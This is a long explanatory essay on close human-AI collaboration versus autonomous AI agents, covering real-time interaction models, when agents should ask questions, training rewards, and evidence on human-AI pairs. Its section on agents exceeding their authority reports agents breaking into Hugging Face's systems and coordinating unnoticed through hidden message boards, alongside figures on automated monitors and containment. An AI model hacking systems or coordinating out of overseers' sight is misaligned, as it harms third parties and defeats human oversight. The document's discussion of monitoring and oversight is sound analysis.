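Thinking Machines Lab wants to get rid of turns altogether. Its *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, begins by criticizing laboratories for treating autonomous work as the most important thing a model can do, and then building models and interfaces with no room for people. The lab quotes the documentation of a leading model, whose developer got better results by letting it run alone. The developer found the model's benefits "less clear" when people used it hands-on, partly because some of them found it too slow. The lab concludes that somebody should build a model quick enough for people to work with.

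It borrows its idea of good communication from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. People understand each other better when they can see and handle the same things, when they receive information as the other person produces it, and when both can send and receive at once. A turn-based model offers little of this. It has no information about what the user is doing while she types or speaks, and it takes in nothing new while it replies.

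Most voice assistants use a separate component to detect when the user has stopped talking. This component is much less capable than the model that generates the replies, and it reacts only to sound. If you ask such an assistant to count your push-ups, it may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because it is waiting for you to speak again. It also can't follow an instruction like "interrupt me when I say something wrong", since it has to wait for you to finish.

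Thinking Machines' system works as follows:

1. Microphone and camera input arrives in slices of 200 milliseconds, a fifth of a second. The system converts the sound into a compact description of its frequencies and cuts the images into small squares. It can take in text too.
2. The model processes one slice of input, then generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
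3. The next slice of input follows immediately in the same sequence. The model therefore has a record of pauses, interruptions and moments when both sides were talking, and it can keep track of how much time has passed.
4. The server keeps this growing sequence in the memory of its processors and adds each new slice to it. Otherwise it would have to set up the conversation again five times a second.
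5. When a question needs more thought than the model can give it on the spot, the model passes it, with the whole conversation so far, to a second model that works in the background. The background model reasons, searches and uses tools while the first one goes on talking and listening.
6. Results come back as the background model produces them, and the first model brings them into the conversation at a suitable moment.

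The lab calls the fast model the interaction model. A person using both models should get quick replies from the interaction model and careful reasoning from the other, so she no longer has to choose between the chatbot and the agent.

In the 20 minutes of the delegated run, which has one point of correction, this system takes in 6,000 slices of input, each 0.2 seconds long. Nobody will make 6,000 corrections, since even saying "wait" takes longer than one slice. The researcher in the speech example sent thirty or forty messages in a whole afternoon. The short slices let her speak as soon as she notices something, while she still remembers exactly what it was.

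The lab tested its first model of this kind, TML-Interaction-Small, against other real-time voice models. The table uses the lab's own published figures to compare the model with two rivals set to reason before they answer.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0 with reasoning | Gemini-3.1-flash-live with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before taking its turn (lower is better) | 0.40 s | 1.63 s | 0.94 s |
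| FD-bench v1.5: handling interruptions and other speech | 77.8 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Audio MultiChallenge: intelligence and following instructions | 43.4 | 48.5 | 36.1 |
| BigBench Audio: accuracy on spoken questions | 75.7 (96.5 with the background model) | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| IFEval: following written instructions | 89.7 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

The interaction model is far ahead on timing, even against the quick settings of the same rivals, the best of which took 0.57 seconds and scored 54.3. GPT-realtime-2.0 beats it on the other three tests when allowed to reason, though the gap on BigBench Audio almost disappears when the background model is switched on. The interaction model also scored below most of its rivals, including the quick ones, on a test of questions about live video.

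These tests measure conversation. In FD-bench v1.5, the model hears recorded audio in which somebody interrupts, says "mm-hmm", turns to talk to another person or speaks in the background, and it has to respond or keep quiet at the right moments. The recording stays the same whatever the model does. Nobody in the test has a problem to solve, so a high score doesn't show whether a person and the model would write a better paper or find a fault sooner. The score still matters because people are unlikely to work closely for long with a model that keeps talking over them.

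The benchmarks also leave out what may be the most important delay for research, which is the time between a spoken correction and a change in the background model's work. Suppose the background model is halfway through a ten-minute analysis when the researcher says that one laboratory's data are unreliable. The interaction model can answer her within half a second, but her correction only matters if the background model changes the analysis. Thinking Machines writes that the two models share their context, which should make this possible, but it reports no test of how quickly or reliably it happens. A pleasant reply from the interaction model could even lead her to think the analysis had changed when it had not.

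The lab lists further limits. Sound and video quickly fill up what the model can keep in view, so very long sessions remain a problem. This matters for a symbiosis, which is supposed to last for months. A poor internet connection spoils the experience. The model has 276 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and uses 12 billion at a time. The lab's larger models were too slow to run this way. VentureBeat noted in May that neither the public nor businesses could use the system yet. The lab planned a limited preview within months and a wider release later in the year.

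### Whether to ask or act

A person who can interrupt an AI system at any time may not know when she should, so the system also has to recognise when it needs her input.

Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym*, a talk on a framework for building and testing agents that work with people, describes the usual ways to arrange a feedback loop. In one, the agent replies each time the person writes. In another, developers fix the sequence of steps in advance, including when the person takes part. Collaborative Gym instead lets the agent decide whether to act, message the person or wait while the person proceeds. The person can also write at any time, but ideally the agent asks for information it lacks before the person has to write. The speaker gives an example of an agent that failed to do this when handling a request involving milk. It searched online for milk at a grocery store in a random city without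 asking what the person wanted or where they were.

One can write down roughly when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* the time the two of them would lose by carrying on with a wrong guess, and *c* the time a question costs the person. Then it should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose it takes two minutes for an agent to ask the user a question and get an answer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has misunderstood which data to use, and the mistake would waste three hours, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so it should ask. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the user would prefer a different label on a graph, and changing it takes one minute, the expected loss is 18 seconds, so the agent should pick a label itself. An agent that asked about both kinds of choice would ask so often that the user would start saying yes without checking.

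The rule fails when an agent misjudges *p*. An agent that is wrong but confident calculates a low expected loss and carries on. *Humans Are Missing from Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites an observational study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which 91.49 per cent of the visible cases where an agent departed from what the user wanted needed an explicit correction from the user. Cases are easiest to see in the record when the user complained, so misunderstandings that the agent quietly corrected, or that nobody noticed, may be missing. This makes the figure a poor estimate of how often agents fail to correct themselves overall, but it still suggests that developers shouldn't rely on an agent's own sense of when it needs help.

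Fixed rules are a partial remedy. AI Engineer's *Coding agents* recommends that an agent stop when it reaches the agreed boundary of its task, when it lacks a decision it needs, or when it has used up a set number of attempts. An agent can apply the boundary and attempt limits without judging its own confidence. The guide also recommends close collaboration when the person's intention is still unsettled or a wrong direction would be hard to reverse, and delegation when the task is clear and a program can check the result. A person and an agent working on a single project may therefore have to switch between the two several times a day.

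### What training rewards

The usual ways of training a model may discourage it from learning to ask good questions. After basic training, developers commonly reward a model for replies that people, or another model standing in for people, rate highly. If the rater sees only one reply, a confident, complete answer tends to look better than a question, even when the answer is based on a guess.

*CollabLLM* (2025) replaces this with a reward that depends on where the conversation goes next. The two rewards look like this:

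- reward for a single reply: the score of that reply, given the conversation so far
- multiturn-aware reward: the average of *R\**(conversation so far + reply + future conversation | *g*) over many possible future conversations

Here *g* is the user's goal, and *R\** is a score for how well a whole conversation served that goal. Nobody can observe future conversations, so the method simulates several continuations of each candidate reply, scores each one, and averages the scores. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the replies that led to better conversations.

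For example, a user might ask for a summary of a medical trial to use in a talk without mentioning the audience. The model can write the summary immediately or first ask who will be listening.

| First reply | Score of the reply alone | Scores of three simulated conversations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary at once | 8 | 9, 5, 4 | 6.0 |
| Asks who the audience is | 4 | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 |

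Writing at once works very well in one of the three simulated futures, where the model guesses the audience correctly. In the other two, the user has to explain what was wrong and wait for a new version. A reward for the reply alone favours writing at once, but the model does better by asking if the reward covers the whole exchange. That reward doesn't teach the model to ask every time. If the user had said the talk was for heart surgeons, writing at once might score 8 or 9 in all three futures, and the question would only waste a turn.

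The method improves on rating single replies, but it has two weaknesses for research. First, a simulated user may be more patient than a real one. If it readily answers five questions in a row, a model trained with it will ask five questions in a row, unless the designers subtract enough from the score for the user's time. The second weakness is harder to repair, because the method scores each conversation against a goal *g* that is already settled. The speech researcher ended her afternoon with a different question from the one she started with, and the remark that changed her mind was a distraction from her original goal. A training method for symbiosis would have to reward a system for helping a person find a better goal without also rewarding it for talking her into an easy one, and such a reward is difficult even to define.

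A start-up called humans& is working on a broader version of the problem. Johnivan (2026), in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, reported that it had raised $480 million by January, before it had a public product. It released nothing until October. Its founders say that current models have been optimised mainly for how much a user immediately likes a reply and how accurate the reply is. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Humans& lavora a un modello AI per la collaborazione umana*, the company plans to train its model in long tasks with several people and several AI systems working together. The model is supposed to remember what it has learned about each person and ask questions as a colleague would. The product might replace a messaging service such as Slack or a shared editor such as Google Docs. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding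 Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority* quotes one founder, Andi Peng, on why she left Anthropic's approach of training a model to work alone for hours: "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

*On joining humans&*, a post by one of the company's researchers in January 2026, suggests that such a system might be rewarded for helping people achieve their stated goals, for whether they feel good about using it days or a long time later, and for helping them form meaningful connections with others. The post acknowledges that these are much harder to train for than the rating of a single reply. One difficulty is that feedback about the past week arrives far less often than ratings of single replies, which can come in thousands of times an hour. Another is working out which replies led to a good result. If a researcher reports after six months that her work has improved, someone has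 to decide which of perhaps ten thousand messages from the system helped. These are sensible aims for a good partner, but in January the company had not yet achieved them, and the large amount of money it has raised is not evidence that the training works.

### How to measure the partnership

Tests so far have used recordings, simulated users and real people. FD-bench v1.5 uses a recording, which cannot respond to what the model does. A simulated user, like the ones in *CollabLLM*'s training, can answer questions and give corrections, and researchers can run it thousands of times at little cost. But a simulated user built from a language model may share habits and blind spots with the model being tested, so the two may communicate more easily than the model would with a person. It also has nothing at stake. Real people are included because they get tired or bored, change their minds and sometimes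 know things that are in no training data. But studying them is slow and expensive, and a one-hour session may reveal little about a partnership meant to last months.

The synergy test that Vaccaro and colleagues use measures only the result. To learn whether a human and an AI worked in a close loop, researchers also need to record how many corrections each made to the other's work, how soon after a mistake the corrections came, and which of them survived into the final version. A pair could produce excellent work without any corrections, but that would be successful delegation rather than a close loop.

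The speaker at Snorkel AI recalls that people often asked whether research on collaboration would simply be "washed away" by the next larger model, as many specialised methods in AI have been. If so, collaboration might not need special tests or training. Thinking Machines' figures suggest that more reasoning does not by itself make a model better at conversation. When GPT-realtime-2.0 reasons more, its score on Audio MultiChallenge rises from 37.6 to 48.5, but its score for handling interruptions rises only from 46.8 to 47.8 and its replies take longer. For Gemini-3.1-flash-live, more reasoning raises the first score and lowers the second, from 54.3 to 45.5. But these figures compare settings of the same model, and a larger model trained differently might still improve at both. Thinking Machines expects its interaction models to get better at interacting as they get bigger, provided that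 interaction is part of what they learn.

### One research task as a loop

Suppose a researcher is studying a language model that solves arithmetic word problems. It answers 90 per cent of them correctly, but only 71 per cent when the problems contain irrelevant details. She wants to know why, and she has an AI system to work with. (The task and its results are invented.)

She and the system both propose explanations, and she goes first. She writes down her guess before the system shows her anything, because she may find it hard to think of a sixth explanation after reading five good ones. Her guess is that the problems with extra details are simply longer. The system then offers its own explanations, each with a quick test. One is that the model tends to use every number it finds. She decides what to test first, and they start with her guess.

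The first fifty answers appear on her screen while the rest are still running, next to the rule the system is using to mark them. The rule mainly assumes that an answer is wrong if it doesn't match the stored one exactly. She notices that several of the "wrong" answers are right but include a unit, such as "12 apples" instead of "12". She tells the system, which changes the rule between two actions and marks the earlier answers again. The system then corrects her about length. It has made the problems just as long by adding irrelevant sentences without numbers, and accuracy is 88 per cent, almost as high as before, so length explains very little. She looks through the remaining mistakes and sees that the extra numbers nearly always count the same kind of thing as the useful ones, such as apples in a problem about apples. She now has a better question to investigate, which is how the model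 decides that a number is relevant.

They agreed at the start when the system must ask, so that asking doesn't depend on how confident the system is. It must ask before it changes the question, the scoring method or the choice of data, does anything it can't undo, or starts a calculation that will take more than two hours. It also stops and asks after three failed attempts at the same step. Each time, it gives her the options and what it expects to follow from each. It decides everything else itself and lists those decisions. If she always gives the same answer to one kind of question, she can drop the requirement to ask it.

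*What they log.* The log records each proposal and who made it, what was on her screen when she decided, what she chose, and which options she turned down. It also records the choices the system made without asking her, which she is least likely to remember. A colleague could later use the log to work out why the project changed direction. The log is also a process trace, so she and her employer should agree beforehand on who may train a system on it.

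After a few months, she might still approve every important step but affect none of them. A high approval rate proves little, since the system's proposals may be good. Approving a page of analysis in four seconds is more worrying. The log offers a better check because it contains the guesses she wrote down first. Suppose she and the system disagreed on ten of forty decisions. If the project followed her view in six of those, she was influencing it. If it followed the system's in all ten, she should find out whether she was persuaded by reasons she can still explain or just gave up.

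Her colleagues can also test her by occasionally slipping a known mistake into the work and seeing whether she finds it. She would agree to this in advance but not know when it would happen. They could also copy the project at a few important decisions, as Li and colleagues did with one of their runs, and let the copy continue without her. If the copies keep reaching the same findings as the original, her corrections are no longer improving the result. Her choice of questions may still matter, and it does if the copies go on to study something she does not care about. But if they also ask the questions she would have asked, and she has missed the planted mistakes, the laboratory's research would be much the same without her.

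## The case for letting AI work on its own

If an AI system would reach the same findings without the researcher, her employer has an obvious reason to let it work alone. Some defenders of autonomous AI go further and think that even experts can hold a system back. An expert may reject a good idea because it looks strange, and she can follow only a few agents closely when her laboratory could run dozens. Such delays also make people who are ill now wait longer for the results.

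### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton are known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has depended too much on human data, meaning what people have written and how they rate a system's answers. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system in mathematics, programming and science. Human data also can't include theorems that nobody has thought of yet.

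Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs automatically.

Silver and Sutton also object to letting experts judge a system's ideas in advance. Suppose a system proposes two new alloys and a chemist scores them before anyone makes them. She gives the familiar one 8 out of 10 and the odd one 3, but the odd one would have been twice as strong. If the system learns from her scores instead of from measured strength, it will propose fewer alloys like the odd one when it should propose more. Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* if it comes from actual results. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report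 whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

People would still choose the goals. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Learning would then go on at two levels, where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable settings:

- the agent chooses its actions to maximise *r*<sub>θ</sub>(measurements)
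- the reward network adjusts *θ* to maximise the user's satisfaction with the outcome

An agent might take thousands of actions between one report from the user and the next, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of autonomous learning. This feedback loop is not a close one, because the user judges the outcome and needn't see the work.

The proposal is most convincing where a measurement comes close to what people want, as with the strength of an alloy. It is harder to name a measurement that would have rewarded a system for changing the speech researcher's question. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered board games and video games but did not progress to open-ended problems. They expect agents that act in the real world to do so. AlphaProof is weak evidence for this expectation, since a proof checker gives as exact a reward as a chess game does.

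Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement also applies to only some of what a person does in a close loop. The chemist may lose a discovery if she vetoes the odd alloy, but if she lets the system make it and then studies the result with the system, she is responding to evidence, as they want. So their argument supports limiting her veto over untested ideas, but not keeping her away from the results.

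### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had already drawn a similar conclusion from the history of AI. He describes a pattern that he thinks keeps recurring. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and the breakthrough comes from a more general method that uses far more computation.

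In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed much more computation. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on their designers' knowledge.

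Sutton is writing about the human knowledge that designers build into a system, so it doesn't follow from his argument that bigger computers will make human collaborators unnecessary. A researcher who corrects an agent's mistake builds nothing into the system, and her correction needn't make the underlying method any less general. The argument applies more directly to a laboratory that spends a year teaching a model how experts like to work when it could have spent that year on better general training. Sutton says that the two approaches need not conflict, but that in practice they compete for researchers' time.

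All of Sutton's cases also have fixed goals, and people invented the search and learning methods that succeeded. His history suggests that researchers are rather good at finding ways for a machine to learn, though bad at telling it what to think. AI systems may take over the work of finding those ways too, but we can't predict when from the history of chess programs.

### One person and many agents

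Suppose an agent needs five minutes of a person's attention for every hour it works. One person can then supervise twelve agents. If she works in a close loop with one of them, she gives up the output of the other eleven, so the loop is worthwhile only if it makes that one result more than twelve times as valuable. It almost certainly won't for routine work, but it sometimes might in research, where one answer to the right question may be worth more than twelve competent answers to the wrong one. This calculation also assumes that she has twelve tasks worth doing and that five minutes is enough to catch the serious mistakes.

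People at the AI companies already work with many agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

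Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." A defender of autonomous AI would see this waiting as waste and want agents that ask less, though some of their questions presumably needed an answer, and the figures don't show how many.

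### The cost of waiting

The computer scientist Jeff Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he takes the dangers extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them, but gives three reasons for going ahead.

Clune starts with the suffering that continues in the meantime. Children die of leukemia, people watch their parents decline with Alzheimer's, and many lack clean water, food or education. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks.

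One can set out the trade-off roughly. Let *d* be the number of years by which a more careful route delays the benefits, *b* the value of one year of them, Δ*p* the amount by which care reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and *V* what the catastrophe would destroy. Then the careful route is better when

Δ*p* × *V* > *d* × *b*.

If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 1,000 years of benefits, a two-year delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it would destroy only 50 years' worth, the reduction has to exceed 4 points. Someone who counts future generations will put the loss very high and accept a long delay, while someone who thinks mainly of people alive today, some of whom would die waiting, will accept a much shorter one. Clune gives no figures, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, so his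 claim that the benefits outweigh the risks is a judgement that others can reasonably reject.

The delay from keeping people in the loop may also be short compared with other delays. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug needs real-world trials however quickly AI designs it. If the trials take years, saving a few weeks on design won't help patients much.

Clune also argues that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so he should try to make it go well. If he is right, staying out would prevent very little. But his company could still make the technology arrive sooner. It has raised US$650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. If enough capable people act on the belief that self-improving AI is inevitable, they help make it so. And even if it is inevitable, its developers can still choose how much people take part in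 building it.

His last reason is that self-improvement can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and failures. One of these, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. This is a good use of autonomy because an automatic search can try far more prompts than human testers can, though people still have to decide which behaviour counts as a failure.

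### How far the laboratories have come

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The same report found that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without intervention, and the figure depends on an AI classifier's judgement of which tasks succeeded. Researchers' use of agents grew for every kind of work between January and August, but high-level planning remained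 a minimal share of what the agents produced.

Anthropic published its own measure later that month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

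Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work measured reached AL5. Anthropic's models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages, so any tendency to misjudge their own part would affect the result.

The rise is striking, but more than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level. Subtracting the 26 per cent leaves at least 64 per cent in which Claude collaborated under close direction. Even at a company where automation was growing this fast, working with people was still the usual arrangement. (Close direction isn't necessarily a close feedback loop.)

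METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, relies less on the company's own judgement, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace did double,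 that share would mean AI raised it from roughly 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times.

Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to make a decision.

Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. So the best outside evidence of AI speeding up AI research is largely evidence about people using AI. That evidence fits Weston and Foerster's claim about the present at least as well as it fits the case for autonomy, but it can't settle the matter, because "assistance" covers both working closely with an AI and delegating a task to it. These measures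 also don't cover the quality of the research, which requires independent tests.

### How often people take part

Most defenders of autonomous AI want people to keep choosing its goals and checking its results. Silver and Sutton let the user set the goal and correct the reward. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The Decoder reports that in one future Anthropic describes, humans still control the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more.

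For the work that people and AI systems do now, the two sides disagree less about whether people should take part than about how often and at what level. On a month-long project, a supervisor might take part six times, by setting the goal on the first day, reviewing progress each Friday and judging the result at the end. Someone in a close loop might make six corrections in a morning. Some views of the future are exceptions. Weston and Foerster quote one writer who expects AI to colonise the galaxy without humans playing a big role, and who thinks we should be proud of it. Anthropic also describes a future of full recursive self-improvement.

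The supervisor's six decisions could still matter more if she understands what she is deciding, but each Friday she has a week of unfamiliar work to catch up on. The person in the close loop knows the work better but may be too busy with details to ask whether the project is worth doing.

### When agents exceed their authority

The main objection to letting agents work alone is that in 2026 some of them did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Straits Times reports that they had coordinated unnoticed through message boards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents that year.

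OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it further restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the restriction mostly moved the work elsewhere.

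OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is trying to build an automated researcher, but he also wrote that the time called for "extreme caution" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Silver and Sutton conceded in 2025 that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, a point Weston and Foerster use against them. Silver and Sutton also claimed some safety benefits: an agent that learns from experience might notice that people are distressed and change what it does, and its developers could correct a bad reward by trial and error. Trial and error works only if the early errors are small enough to recover from. They add that physical experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement. But AI research takes place largely on computers, so this limit applies least to the work that self-improvement depends on.

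A better reply to the objection is that the remedy is containment and monitoring, not closer collaboration. Containment limits what an agent can reach, so it can't do much harm even if it tries. Monitoring checks its actions automatically. A human collaborator sees only what the agent shows her, so she wouldn't see a hidden message board that agents were using, and she can't watch them all the time.

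The volume of work supports this reply. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Checking all of the billion-plus decisions by hand, at one second each, would have taken more than 1,600 full-time workers that month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automatic checks, and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

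These numbers include only what the monitors caught, so they don't show how much was missed. They also describe a laboratory that has already chosen to run tens of thousands of agents. If researchers worked closely with a few agents each, there would be much less to monitor, though the agents would still need containment, because even a close collaborator can miss things. An agent can also follow every rule and still spend a week on research that is useless or that leads somewhere its developers would not want to go. A monitor that looks only for forbidden actions would not catch this, so somebody has to understand the work well enough to notice.

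## Whether a human still improves the result

Someone who knows an AI system's work well enough to catch its mistakes can also make a right answer wrong. As the system improves, she has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers she could spoil. Simple algebra shows when her changes start to do more harm than good.

### How good a checker has to be

Suppose an AI system answers questions, and a person reviews every answer and has the final say. (This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experiment.) Three quantities describe the pair:

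- *a*: the share of answers the system gets right alone
- *c*: the chance that the person corrects an answer if it is wrong
- *w*: the chance that the person wrongly overturns an answer if it is right

The pair's correct answers are the right ones she left alone plus the wrong ones she fixed:

pair's accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

She improves the result only if this is greater than *a*, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *aw*. Rearranged, the condition is

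*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors (*c* = 0.5) and overturns 5 per cent of its right answers (*w* = 0.05). Then *c*/*w* is 10.

| System alone | Pair | Change in percentage points | *c*/*w* she must exceed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +6 | 4 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 | 19 |
| 99% | 94.55% | −4.45 | 99 |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she no longer improves the result once the system is about 91 per cent accurate. In 1,000 answers from the 95 per cent system, she fixes 25 of the 50 errors and spoils about 48 of the 950 right answers. To improve on that system while still catching half its errors, she would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 38. With the 99 per cent system, the limit is one in 198.

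The calculation treats *c* and *w* as constant, but they may get worse as the system improves. The remaining errors may be the hardest to see, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully (this is part of what researchers call automation bias). The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If each error she fixes matters ten times as much as each one she introduces, she still slightly improves the result when the system is 99 per cent accurate.

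The model also assumes that the question is settled and that each answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to two partners drafting an essay together, or to the speech researcher who discovered that she was asking the wrong question. It doesn't account for where a person's judgement comes from. A doctor who has talked to the patient may have information the system lacks, and can then correct many errors while changing few right answers to wrong ones.

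### What the experiments found

The hotel reviews and bird images that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show that the result depends a lot on the person. The AI system was 73 per cent accurate at both tasks, so in each case people needed a ratio of *c* to *w* above about 2.7 to improve on it. People were better than the system at classifying birds and raised its accuracy to 90 per cent, so they must have fixed at least 17 of every 27 mistakes. They were much worse than the system at the reviews, and they lowered its accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

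Their 2024 meta-analysis found this pattern more widely. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size, labelled *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, pairs did better than people alone (augmentation), with a *g* of +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But on average the pairs did worse than the person or the AI system, whichever was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23, so they did not achieve synergy.

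When the person was better alone, the pair did better than either of them (+0.46), but when the AI system was better alone, the pair did worse than the system (−0.54). Pairs also did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and seemed to do better on creation tasks, where they write or design something (+0.19). That gain could be due to chance because only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, which is close to the arrangement in the formula.

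Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
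| Evidence for the second comparison | 106 experiments | 54 experiments |

The arrival of generative AI has not, so far, turned the average loss into a gain. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that pairs have got worse, though, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

AI agents carried out almost the whole analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small but reassuring. A larger problem is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually appear well after the models they test, so its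 average probably describes weaker systems than people were using in late 2026.

For anyone designing a partnership, the most useful finding is that pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the newer result is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The newer analysis also includes any experiment in which a person and generative AI worked on a task together, so its average doesn't measure the effect of close feedback loops specifically.

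### Diagnosis, and tools that fall short of automation

In a study published in April 2024, researchers at MIT gave radiologists the predictions of an AI diagnostic tool called CheXpert. The tool did better than two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not, on average, improve their performance. The economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google wrote in The Atlantic that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but the sentence they quote from the study supports only the claim that it did not improve.

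The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident, and deferred to it when it was uncertain even when their own judgement was better. In the formula's terms, they overturned too many right answers and corrected too few wrong ones. Yet they had information the tool lacked, including patients' medical histories and what they had told their doctors. The radiologists and the tool could have complemented each other, but the radiologists could only accept the tool's prediction or go with their own.

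Autor and Manyika see this as a tool designed for full automation that falls short and so works badly as a collaborator. Designers who expect a tool to do a whole job have little reason to help an expert follow its work. If the tool turns out to be unreliable, the expert has to catch its failures after seeing only a finished answer or a sudden emergency.

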